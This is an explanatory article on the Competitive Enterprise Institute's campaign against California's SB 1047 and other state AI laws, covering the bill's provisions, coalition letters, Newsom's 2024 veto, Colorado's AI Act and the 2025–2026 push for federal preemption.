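# The Competitive Enterprise Institute's opposition to California's SB 1047 and other state AI laws

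## The institute and the California bill, to mid-2024

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) is a free-market policy group in Washington, D.C., that campaigns against regulation across most of the American economy. In 2024 it joined the opposition to California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The governor vetoed the bill, and by January 2026 CEI was asking Congress to override some state AI laws.

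### A campaigning think tank

Fred Smith Jr. launched the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) from his family's kitchen on March 9, 1984, according to the institute's *It All Started in the Kitchen*. Its mission, according to CEI's *Our Mission*, is "to reform America's unaccountable regulatory state". CEI's *Research independence* lists individuals, businesses and foundations as donors and rules out government funding, but it names no donors, so it does not show whether companies with a stake in AI rules contribute. Surf Wiki, a copy of Wikipedia's entry, puts CEI's 2024 revenue at $8.84 million.

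CEI's Center for Technology & Innovation handled its technology policy. Jessica Melugin directed the center and worked on antitrust, online privacy, social media and AI. CEI's page *Jessica Melugin* now describes her directorship in the past tense. James Broughel, an economist and senior fellow, wrote the longer papers on AI.

The institute publishes studies, blog posts and newspaper articles, testifies before Congress, comments on proposed federal rules and goes to court. It also signs coalition letters, which several organizations send jointly to lawmakers. A signature on such a letter shows that CEI agreed with the text, not that anyone at CEI wrote it. The institute's two best-documented acts on state AI laws are coalition letters, both signed by Melugin, so its own papers are a better guide to its views and reasoning.

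### Who has to prove what

Most of those papers are based on an objection to the precautionary principle, the rule that whoever introduces a technology must show it is safe before using it. CEI's *Precautionary Petard* describes the rule as making new products wait "until we know they won't endanger health, safety, or biodiversity". CEI opposed the principle long before it wrote about AI. When AIDS activists protested against the Food and Drug Administration to demand faster drug approvals, the institute supported them, and it later defended bioengineered food and farm chemicals.

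Conko (2011), in *Reject the Precautionary Principle, a Threat to Technological Progress*, set out the general argument for CEI. Conko argued that nothing is free of risk, including the products people already use, and that a new drug or car part often replaces something more dangerous. A regulator who keeps the new product off the market until its maker proves it safe therefore leaves people exposed to the older danger. Conko would instead require regulators, where possible, to show "with clear and convincing evidence" that a product does more harm than good before they can block it.

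In October 2023, Broughel's *Rules for Robots* applied this to AI. It said any proposed rule should go through four steps drawn from decades of federal practice: demonstrate that a problem exists, define the desired outcome, list the alternatives, and rank them by cost, benefit or risk. The alternatives must include doing nothing and relying on existing law, since privacy, discrimination and consumer-protection statutes may reach many AI harms. For other harms, Broughel preferred to "wait and see" and deal with risks as they emerge. A companion post, CEI's *It's time to bring reason to emotional AI debates*, said "the burden of proof must lie with those advocating for top-down regulation". Melugin took the same position in an opinion piece for Fox News. CEI's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a chapter of its agenda for Congress, repeated the four steps and urged members to reject any licensing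 or pre-approval of AI models.

Waiting for harm is harder to defend when the harm could be irreversible. Broughel conceded that the approach "may not work for existential risks", meaning threats to humanity's survival, though early warning signs would presumably appear. Broughel then compared prevention by regulation with what the paper calls resilience (markets, wealth and adaptation) across eight scenarios for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. Resilience comes out ahead in four scenarios and prevention in none outright, so Broughel concludes that resilience should be the default. The tally is weak support for that conclusion, because in two of the four the technology is impossible or harmless, and in the other two prevention cannot work, so nobody would choose it. The table leaves the disputed cases open, including the one where the danger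 is existential and a cheap remedy exists.

The paper also makes an exception for harms that are fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, where strict oversight can make sense. Broughel's example is software that would probably make dangerous pathogens easy to produce, and he considers it reasonable to restrict access to it by law. Biological weapons were among the first harms named in the California bill, so the two sides were closer than their rhetoric suggests on the kind of danger that could justify precaution. They disagreed about who should have to establish the danger, and when.

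### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. According to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, the text changed five times in the Senate and again on June 5, after it had reached the Assembly. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 on May 21, according to Tech Policy Press. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) explains in detail how the March 20 version would work. The description below follows that analysis and notes later changes.

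The bill covered AI models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), as well as models likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks. The smallest computing cluster under the bill's definition, with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, would reach that threshold in about eleven and a half days at full capacity. By June the definition also included a training cost. That month's coalition letter describes covered models as those that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The cost threshold kept small firms out, but it did not address a doubt Broughel had raised in 2023 about a proposed pause on AI research. He had argued that there was little evidence that more processing power means more risk.

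The bill's concern was with any "hazardous capability" of such a model. The term meant that someone could use the model to cause one of a few grave harms, in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without it. The harms were:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- at least $500 million of damage from a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a person;
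- other threats of comparable severity.

A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new data). This mattered most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify.

A developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by showing that its model had no hazardous capability. The March text called this a "positive safety determination" and required developers to find out, before training, whether they could make one. In April the drafters renamed it the "limited duty exemption" and replaced "require" with "authorize", as the marked-up text in *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) shows. An industry letter of May 8, published by the software trade association SIIA (2024), still objected to a compulsory "positive safety determination". After the renaming, a developer still had to "reasonably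 exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might "come close to possessing" one, allowing for a safety margin and later modifications.

*Thoughts on SB 1047*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, explains how a developer could show this for a model that did not yet exist. The developer could argue that the new model would be strictly weaker than an existing one that either already had the exemption or was not covered and "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities. In principle, then, only the companies developing the most advanced models would have had to make the case without relying on an existing model.

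Before training a model, a developer without the exemption had to protect it against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down, and follow federal and state guidance and industry best practice. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol that included its testing procedures, put senior staff in charge of carrying it out, and give the state a copy. Training could not begin if there remained an "unreasonable risk" that a person, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm.

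After training, the developer had to test whether the model qualified for the exemption. If it did, the developer certified this to the state. If it did not, the developer needed reasonable safeguards before release, covering both the model and any derivative that others might build from it, and had to make harms traceable to the model and its user as far as was reasonably possible. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk, just as it could not train one. Later duties included periodic reassessment, an annual certificate signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, and a report of any safety incident within 72 hours. A developer who had wrongly claimed the exemption in good faith stayed in compliance by reporting the error within 30 days of finishing training and halting the model until it met the other duties.

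The bill's standard was "reasonably exclude the possibility" for the exemption and "unreasonable risk" for the bans on training and release. Early drafts also held developers to "reasonable assurance". *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) notes that later amendments weakened this to "reasonable care". None of these phrases requires certainty, but the first is still a strict test because a developer had to exclude a possibility, even for versions of the model that strangers might make.

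The R Street Institute's June *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* calls the exemption the precautionary principle in statutory form. The label partly fits, because the developer bore the burden of proof before any harm had occurred. But a developer who failed to meet that burden could still train and release the model under safeguards, whereas the principle, as CEI defines it, would have kept the product off the market.

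The March version of the bill required developers without the exemption, and operators of large computing clusters, to be able to carry out a full shutdown. Advocates of open models objected that nobody can switch off copies running on other people's machines. According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, the early June amendments addressed this by excluding models obtained under "a license that was not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis". If the license was open to anyone, the developer did not have to be able to shut down copies obtained under it.

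The Frontier Model Division, a new office in the state's Department of Technology, would have received the certificates, issued standards, accredited outside auditors, published anonymized incident reports and advised the attorney general on possible violations. The committee's non-exhaustive list of the division's tasks includes nothing about fees on developers.

The attorney general could enforce the bill by asking a court for damages, an injunction, a full shutdown or deletion of the model. According to the committee, these remedies were available only in response to "harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety", so the state could act before a disaster but not over paperwork violations alone. Civil penalties ran up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a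 model that cost $100 million by that measure. Courts could also disregard a corporate structure that a company had set up to avoid liability. In the committee's account, the criminal exposure came from one requirement, that developers certify the safety determination "under penalty of perjury". Perjury ordinarily means swearing to something one knows to be false.

SB 1047 would have added these duties to existing law. California already holds people liable for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care", and the bill expressly preserved every such remedy. CEI wanted to rely on this liability after the fact, which would have stayed in place, and objected to the duties that would have applied before any harm occurred.

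### Supporters and opponents

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored the bill. The deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio made their side's clearest case in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (Bengio 2024), an article that Wiener's office helped to place in *Fortune*. Bengio argued that companies had already promised the White House much of what the bill required, and that a legal duty would hold reckless companies to the same terms as careful ones. He wanted checks before release because a developer cannot recall an open model afterwards, and he wanted states to act because Congress was gridlocked. He also compared AI with medicines and aircraft, where the public does not let companies "grade their own homework". That comparison fits a little awkwardly with his praise for a bill that relied on developers'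 own risk assessments, and the example of medicines would not have persuaded CEI, which had been attacking drug regulation for decades.

The bill's opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce, the tech lobby Chamber of Progress, a coalition of industry associations, the developers Google, Meta and OpenAI, and a group of free-market organizations, among them CEI. The California Chamber of Commerce published its objections in April (CalChamber 2024).

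On June 5 Broughel published a column on the bill in *Forbes*, excerpted in CEI's *California's SB 1047 Won't Address Existential Risks From AI*. He credited Wiener with genuine concern but judged the bill unlikely to have any meaningful effect on the risk of human extinction. CEI then signed the coalition letter, which ALEC Action (2024), another signatory, dates to June 14. Within a week the bill had changed again. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed amendments that put the Frontier Model Division under a new board, added third-party audits from 2028 and removed the limited duty exemption. The committee passed the bill unanimously on June 19.

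## The June 2024 letter against SB 1047 and the veto

Ten people signed the coalition letter to Senator Wiener and the legislature, and the International Center for Law & Economics published it. Jessica Melugin signed for CEI. Eight others signed for organizations including the R Street Institute, ALEC Action and the Center for Data Innovation, and the economist Vance Ginn signed as a former White House budget official. They asked for "substantial changes" to the bill or its complete withdrawal.

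The published copy has no date, but ALEC Action dates the letter June 14, and its wording shows that it addresses the June 5 version of the bill. Its definition of a covered model includes the $100 million cost test, which first appeared in that version. Its first objection is to the limited duty exemption, which the next version in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024), from June 20, no longer contained.

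CEI's own writing that year made different arguments from the letter. Broughel's *Forbes* column had argued that the bill would do little about the risk of extinction, while the letter's objection was that it would burden developers too heavily. In a notice for a 2024 lunch with Broughel, CEI criticized the European Union's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI, and asked why governments should not "allow market discovery and development" instead. Melugin's signature on the letter is the best evidence of CEI's position on the details of liability, cost and thresholds in SB 1047.

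### Liability for other people's misuse

The signers objected first that the exemption "would require developers to guarantee that their models cannot be misused", even before training. The June 5 text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) required less. The exemption was optional, and developers who claimed it had to give only "reasonable assurance", which the bill defined as less than "full certainty or practical certainty". A mistaken claim counted as unreasonable if the developer had overlooked a reasonably foreseeable risk, meaning one that another developer of a comparable model, or a standards or testing body, had already identified by the time of release.

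The complaint about timing was stronger. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) called the exemption a "perpetual catch-22", because a developer cannot test a model without training it and, as the chamber read the bill, could not train it before determining that it qualified. That reading was wrong, since a developer could skip the exemption and train under the bill's other duties. But *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the June 18 hearing, agreed that it was confusing to ask for an assessment of a model "before it exists". The analysis proposed abolishing the exemption, which was hardly what the signers wanted, since it left every developer of a covered model with the full set of duties.

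The letter also warned of "criminal and civil liability for actions beyond their control". Adam Thierer, who signed for R Street, went further in a piece excerpted in the R Street Institute's *Applying the Precautionary Principle to AI Will Kill Tech Progress*, writing that a developer could face criminal penalties if someone else used its model for nefarious purposes. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) points out, however, that the bill's criminal sanction was for perjury in a developer's certificates, which requires a deliberate falsehood. Someone else's misuse of a model therefore could not make an honest certificate criminal. Wiener told the bill's critics in the venture capital industry that "good faith mistakes are not perjury".

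Some unease about the certificates was still reasonable. Each year a senior officer would have had to describe the hazardous capabilities that a model "may reasonably possess", and few executives would want to swear to such an estimate. Brookings also reports a fear that an ambitious prosecutor might exploit the perjury clause, though it notes that convictions are rare.

The letter was more accurate about civil liability. A developer's safeguards had to cover models that others derived from its own, so a user's conduct could well have led to a lawsuit against the original developer. The state would still have had to show that the developer had broken one of its own duties. The June 5 text allowed injunctions only after harm or under an imminent threat, but it set no such condition on penalties, so the attorney general could in principle have sought a penalty for poor precautions alone.

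### Costs and the threat to leave California

The signers named two expenses, "implementing safety guidance from multiple sources" and fees to fund the Frontier Model Division, but did not estimate the amount of either. Both were in the bill, which let the division charge fees up to the reasonable cost of its work.

The letter said that the burden would fall on "many AI companies", which is difficult to reconcile with a $100 million threshold. According to the Assembly committee's staff, the most advanced models of mid-2024 had used roughly a tenth of the computation that would bring them under the bill. The staff called the requirements "not onerous" and said that they broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. The staff had no cost estimate either. If compliance work on a $110 million training run cost $1 million, it would add less than 1 percent to the computing cost. The signers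 overlooked the operators of large computing clusters, whose obligations would have helped their case. The bill would have required these operators to identify customers buying enough capacity to train a covered model, keep records for seven years and be able to shut the machines down in an emergency.

They then argued that even a marginal shift of AI startups to other states could hurt California, which had a budget deficit and relied on taxing capital gains. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, rejected the idea that the bill would decide whether AI development stayed in the state (Gandhi (2024), in *California shouldn't buy Big Tech talking point*). The bill's text gives that reply some support, because it defined a developer as whoever created, owned or was responsible for a model, wherever the company had its offices. Moving the headquarters to Texas would therefore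 not clearly have ended a company's duties. The law firm Covington & Burling thought the bill would probably have set "a de facto national safety standard" (*California Governor Vetoes AI Safety Bill* (2024)), and a company gains little by moving to another state if the standard is national. Founders might still have avoided California for fear of what the legislature would do next, but the letter contains no evidence of how many would.

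### The $100 million line

The signers made a stronger case against the threshold. They pointed out that the cost of a training run is not always obvious, and feared that the Frontier Model Division would search companies' finances for models that ought to be covered. The bill partly addressed the first point by basing the cost on the average market price of cloud computing, "as reasonably assessed by the developer", instead of what the company had spent.

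Their more serious complaint was that the bill could cover one model and exempt an identical one. To use invented figures, suppose a company trains a model with just over 10^26 operations when that much computation costs $110 million. The bill covers the model. If prices fall by 30 percent a year, the same run costs $110 million × 0.7^0.5, or about $92 million, six months later, and a competitor who repeats it has no duties under the bill. At that rate, the price drops below the $100 million threshold after little more than three months. The effect is weaker for more expensive runs, since a $200 million run would take nearly two years to fall below the threshold. Adjusting the threshold for inflation, as the bill did from 2026, would exempt slightly more models.

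The committee's staff effectively conceded the point. They wrote that the legislature might have to change the figure if a 10^26-operation run became cheaper than $100 million and such models proved capable of critical harm. Brookings defends the cost test as a deliberate way to keep smaller companies out of the bill as computing became cheaper. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, thezvi, a supporter of the bill, expected little practical loss, because by the time a model could be trained for $100 million, someone else would have trained a bigger one, and the cheaper model could have claimed the exemption by comparison.

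That argument works only if the bigger model was exempt. If the bigger model had a hazardous capability, a cheaper model with the same capability would be just as dangerous but unregulated. The signers had found a real gap in the bill, but that gap is a better reason to extend the bill to cheaper models than to withdraw it.

They also wrote that a company which trained one model above the threshold would "be regulated in perpetuity". This was roughly true of the model but not of the company, whose smaller models stayed outside the bill. The price test applied at the time of training, so the model would stay covered if prices later fell, and the June 5 text required annual certificates with no end date. Even the covered model, though, could be freed from most of the requirements if tests after training showed that it qualified for the exemption. The June 18 amendments limited the annual certificates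 to the period in which the model, or a version the developer controlled, remained in use or available. The final text, the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, required developers to keep their safety protocols for five years beyond that.

### Open-weight models

The letter concedes that the bill "would not ban any existing open-source model" but predicts a "gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier". Tech Policy Press' *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* independently makes the same argument, that a law can restrict open models indirectly and attract less scrutiny than an outright ban.

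The bill could plausibly have discouraged open releases without any official prohibiting them. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can filter requests, close abusive accounts and fix safeguards that fail, but a company that publishes the weights can do none of this for the copies other people hold. The bill's safeguard duties and its ban on unreasonably risky releases applied to both. Brookings reports that a determined person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. As models became more capable, a company's lawyers would find it harder to call an open release reasonable, and at some point they would advise against it.

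The developer's share of this risk depended on when responsibility passed to the person who modified the model. In the June 5 text, it passed once that person had used more than 25 percent of the original training computation. The June 18 amendments replaced the percentage with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations, which is 30 percent of the computation used to train a model at the threshold. The committee's staff doubted that the original developer could take responsibility for every modification below that limit. They noted that OpenAI's models begin to change their behavior after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens (small units of text), while GPT-4, according to leaked figures, was trained on 13 trillion, or 65 million times as many. A modification far below the bill's limit could therefore still undo a model's safeguards.

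The shutdown duty was less of a threat because, even in the June 5 text, it covered only copies on machines that the developer or a cluster operator controlled. The June 18 redraft was less clear, requiring the ability to shut down "a covered model" without specifying whose. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li later argued that the duty would kill open-source AI, a claim Brookings considers debatable because of that wording.

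According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener answered that the bill encouraged developers to reduce risks early without unduly burdening the open ecosystem. Brookings adds that ordinary negligence law already requires reasonable care, so the bill would deter open releases only where it went beyond that law. This reply is especially awkward for CEI, which wanted to rely on existing liability, because that liability also discourages publishing a dangerous model if a court would find it careless to do so.

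The letter's third and fourth objections are also in tension. If the bill stops covering models once they cost less than $100 million to train, it also doesn't cover open-weight developers who follow some distance behind the leaders. The models of mid-2024 were already below the threshold. The bill endangered only the open release of the largest future models while they were still expensive to train. That loss is narrower than the one the signers described, but it is real for researchers who need access to the best systems.

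### The August amendments

The legislature amended the bill again in July and twice in August. The last changes addressed much of the letter's criticism about liability. They replaced the penalty of perjury for false statements with civil liability, and "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a standard with a long history in the courts. The attorney general could now sue only once a critical harm had occurred or was imminent, a change that Brookings attributes to a request from the AI developer Anthropic.

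The amendments did less to address cost. They removed the Frontier Model Division, whose fees the signers had opposed, but kept a Board of Frontier Models and a requirement to hire outside auditors that was not in the June 5 text. The $100 million threshold and the anomaly in the example above also remained.

For open models, the drafters limited the shutdown duty to models "controlled by a developer" and set a $10 million threshold for fine-tuning. Anyone who spent less than that adapting a covered model had no duties under the bill, but the company that had released the weights remained answerable for those modifications.

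On August 27, eight organizations, including Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, TechFreedom and R Street, still urged Governor Gavin Newsom to consider a veto (R Street Institute, *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, 2024). CEI did not sign, and R Street was the only organization represented on both this letter and the June one. The eight acknowledged that the bill's supporters had made several amendments in good faith, but objected that it still regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. They called the harms "entirely theoretical", since nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. They also argued that the average market price, which the bill had adopted to measure costs, would be very hard to determine because cloud customers negotiate individual prices and discounts. The June letter had raised a similar doubt about measuring costs.

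### The votes and the veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. In May, when the bill was stricter, only one senator had voted against it. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

Newsom's veto message also criticized the threshold, but for nearly the opposite reason. The letter's signers complained that the bill would burden companies for investing heavily. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) quotes Newsom as writing that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models. Michigan Public (2024) also reported his point that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. That reasoning would lead to rules for more models, chosen by the risk they pose. Newsom shared the signers' worry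 about innovation and objected to "stringent standards" for even the basic functions of a large system. That objection is closer to the August letter's case for regulating uses.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state cannot wait for a major catastrophe before it acts, according to the full veto message reprinted by thezvi in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*. Broughel had recommended waiting for most harms to appear. Newsom also accepted that California might need to regulate alone if Congress did not act. The June signers had objected that the bill would make the state an "unfortunate outlier".

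Daniel Castro, who had signed the June letter for the Center for Data Innovation, welcomed the veto as "the right decision for California's digital economy" in ITIF's *Governor Newsom's Veto of CA AI Legislation Is a Win for Innovation* (2024). It is unclear whether the letter contributed to the veto. Large AI developers also opposed the bill, and eight of California's members of Congress had written to Newsom against it. Covington & Burling describes such public appeals from the delegation, which included former House speaker Nancy Pelosi, as rare. Newsom said that the bill "had created its own weather system", which *California's AI Act Vetoed*, in Communications of the ACM, connects with the intense lobbying on both sides.

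The Assembly committee's staff quoted CalChamber at length when explaining the amendments that dropped the exemption and rewrote the shutdown duty, and Anthropic asked for the amendment that limited lawsuits before harm occurs. No similar evidence connects the coalition letter to a change in the bill or to the veto. The signers had addressed the letter to the legislature, which passed the bill anyway.

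## From Colorado's AI Act to federal preemption, 2024 to 2026

In May 2024, while California was debating SB 1047, Colorado passed a different kind of AI law, SB 24-205. It covered the use of AI in important decisions about people, regardless of the model's size. In 2025 several of CEI's allies tried to delay the law, and CEI asked Congress for federal preemption, which means overriding state law with federal law.

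### Colorado's law and its replacement

SB 24-205 applied to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that played a substantial part in consequential decisions such as hiring. Developers and the businesses using their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. They also had to assess their products for discrimination and disclose the risks, according to *Colorado's SB24-205*, a document from the New Mexico Legislature. The attorney general could write rules and enforce the law. Individuals could not sue under it, according to a policy brief from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

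TechFreedom's *Please Pause and Improve Colorado's AI Law (SB 24-205)* (2025), the best-documented letter against the law, went to the governor and legislature on August 21. CEI did not sign it, but the 20 signatories include R Street, ALEC Action and Vance Ginn, who had all joined CEI in opposing SB 1047. The signatories asked the state to postpone the law from February 2026 to August 2027 and to narrow it in the meantime. They wrote that employers would face frequent paperwork even for routine tools and that companies outside Colorado would also feel pressure to comply.

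The letter's best point was that the law was unclear. A state task force had already found that "consequential decisions" and "substantial factor", two terms that help determine which systems the law covers, needed clarification. The signatories were less consistent about what states should regulate. NetChoice, TechFreedom and R Street had wanted California to regulate misuse instead of development, but they signed this letter against a law about particular uses.

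Colorado postponed the law only until June 30, 2026, and replaced it weeks before that date. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes the new law, SB 26-189, as a lighter framework that mainly requires disclosure. As the title indicates, the Federal Trade Commission wanted Colorado to narrow the law further.

### CEI turns to Congress

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's own statements about state AI laws are brief, and they became broader during 2025. In January the institute advised Congress to "consider ways to pre-empt" state laws that were sweeping and hostile to innovation. In April, *Jessica Melugin Testimony before House Judiciary Subcommittee on the Administrative State* went a little further. The testimony was about antitrust, but in one clause Melugin encouraged Congress to preempt the "growing patchwork" of state rules.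 Critics use "patchwork" to describe differing state laws, all of which a company selling nationwide must obey.

The House soon went much further, voting 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing laws on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. The Senate tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the moratorium's backers also cut it to five years and exempted general laws that do not single out AI. Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year AI State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025) reports that, despite these concessions, the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the provision, on an amendment by Republican Marsha Blackburn and Democrat Maria Cantwell. Melugin had covered the House version in the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by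 House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*, a news report that gave both sides and took no position. CEI has publicly supported preemption in general, but that does not amount to an endorsement of the ten-year ban.

In October the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2025) told the White House science office that preemption was "likely the single best thing Congress could do" to promote AI. Most of the submission was again about antitrust, but the institute also argued that much of AI is interstate commerce and is therefore "a matter for federal instead of state authorities". The premise is sound, but it shows only that Congress may preempt state laws, not that it should. Until Congress acts, states can generally regulate products sold within their borders, even if the maker is elsewhere.

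Supporters next tried to put preemption into the annual defense bill. That attempt stalled too, and *Reason* magazine judged in early December that a separate bill would fall short of the 60 votes needed to overcome a Senate filibuster. On December 11 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that he considered onerous. CEI welcomed it in a statement titled *AI Executive Order preempts state regulation, promotes US competitiveness*. The title is inaccurate. Loeb & Loeb's *President Trump's Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework* (2025) explains that a president cannot override state laws on his own authority. Melugin was more careful in the statement and asked Congress to codify the approach, but also called for preempting "most state AI regulation", a much larger category than the sweeping laws that CEI had singled out in January.

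None of these four statements examines a particular state's law. The October submission comes closest, citing an American Enterprise Institute article on the "hidden price tag" of a California bill in a footnote. The full argument is in a letter that CEI co-signed.

### The letter of January 2026

On January 28, 2026, Melugin and 42 others signed *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations*, a letter to Congress from Americans for Prosperity. The conservative advocacy group led the effort, according to Alliance for the Future's *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption*. Six of the ten signers of the June 2024 letter signed again, including Thierer and Ginn. This time industry associations joined them, including NetChoice, the Consumer Technology Association and the Computer & Communications Industry Association.

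The signers pointed to the hundreds of AI bills that states had introduced. They argued that different rules in different states make compliance more expensive, and that companies pass the expense on through higher prices and fewer choices. A large company can absorb these costs, but a startup may not be able to, so the rules protect established firms from competition. The signers also argued that because AI systems operate across state borders, a few states can set policy for the whole country. They concluded that Congress should temporarily preempt "certain" state laws specific to AI while it worked out a national framework.

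The request was narrower than Melugin's in December, and it was vague. The signers didn't name any state law they wanted Congress to preempt, say how long the pause should last, or estimate any costs.

Two parts of the argument are also in tension. If California effectively sets the national standard, most companies will follow its rule everywhere and will not need 50 compliance programs. It is still fair to object to California making that rule, since a Texan cannot vote out a California legislator, but that objection is separate from the one about cost. If states impose incompatible rules, the cost argument is stronger, but no single state is setting national policy. Both problems can exist, though probably not in the same area of law.

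### How much of a patchwork there is

Critics of state AI regulation often cite the number of bills introduced when they should cite the number enacted. In *1,000 AI Bills*, Frazier and Thierer (2025) counted 1,000 bills that state lawmakers had introduced in just over four months of 2025. By September, states had enacted more than 100 AI-related measures that year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Lawmakers Warned of Risks in Chilling State AI Regulation*, or roughly one for every ten bills introduced by May. CEI's October submission combined the two categories, citing about 1,000 bills "enacted or pending" and then describing the compliance burden of "that regulatory landscape". Companies do not have to comply with pending bills, although they may spend money preparing for them.

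Not every AI bill restricts AI. The Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation ban left out of Trump agenda law* noted that Montana, Ohio and New Hampshire were moving toward "right to compute" measures, which protect activities that AI development depends on. Still, Loeb & Loeb's *States Forging Ahead With New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition* (2026) counted 44 states with at least one AI law.

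The closest successors to SB 1047 are three state laws on frontier models, the most capable systems. Newsom signed California's SB 53, another Wiener bill, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315. Instead of restricting releases, as SB 1047 would have done, the newer laws mainly require companies to publish information:

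- a safety framework describing how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks;
- a report on each new model's abilities, limits and test results;
- notice to the authorities of serious incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights.

These laws are a poor example of a patchwork. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes the three states' transparency provisions as "substantially identical", so a company could largely use the same documents in all three. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that also includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The laws differ in places. Illinois requires independent audits, and New York's financial regulator can write further rules, which could later make the laws diverge. But the current requirements don't conflict, so a company can obey all three laws by meeting the strictest requirement on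 each point.

The small-business argument doesn't fit these laws well either, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act were both aimed at large developers, as Gluck (2025) points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. SB 53 also doesn't appear to be expensive to obey. Bullock notes that Elon Musk's company xAI met its requirements with a "barebones" framework written in general terms. The lack of detail is a problem for the law's supporters, who wanted meaningful disclosure.

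The signers had a better case against laws like Colorado's original one, SB 24-205, which applied to ordinary employers. But Colorado replaced that law before it took effect, so nobody could measure what it cost to operate under it, and the available figures are forecasts. The James Madison Institute, which signed both the Colorado letter and the January one, calculated that similar rules would cost Florida's economy $38 billion. It also cited an estimate of $5 million a year for the Colorado government's expenses. The Common Sense Institute (2025) projected the effects on Colorado businesses but mostly left out the effects on consumers, so its analysis cannot show whether the costs would have exceeded the benefits.

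This lack of evidence is a particular problem for CEI because its own four-step test begins by requiring proof that a problem exists, and a federal law that overrides state laws is also an intervention. CEI could answer that preemption removes regulation, so the burden of proof should stay on the states, but that assumes the state laws do more harm than good, which the two sides dispute.

### What would replace the state laws

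State officials in both parties opposed the 2025 moratorium. Forty attorneys general wrote that it would take away their ability to protect consumers from high-risk uses of AI, according to Melugin's report for the Washington Examiner. Kelley Drye's *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort to Block State AI* (2025) observed that it would also have frozen the law just as many states were starting to enforce their rules. In California, 35 legislators from both parties warned that it could obstruct enforcement of laws against deepfake scams and AI-generated child pornography.

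Hester and Marcus (2025), in *On AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States Off at the Knees*, called the moratorium a major step backwards. Katie Fry Hester, a Maryland state senator, and Marcus adapted the article from an open letter co-signed by Robert Rodriguez, the sponsor of Colorado's law. Michelle Lopes Maldonado, a Virginia delegate, argued that states need to act on matters that interest the federal government less, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers Oppose Ban on State AI Laws* (2025). One example is Tennessee's law against cloning musicians' voices without authorization. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* suggests that a federal freeze might have made that law impossible.

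Legal scholars and policy groups focused on the lack of a federal replacement. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) warned of a "regulatory vacuum". Writers for the Carnegie Endowment made the same point about the original moratorium and concluded that universal preemption was probably unnecessary for now, but they were open to some federal action and suggested starting with national security. The Center for American Progress added that when the internet was new, Congress had often waited for concrete evidence of conflicts before acting.

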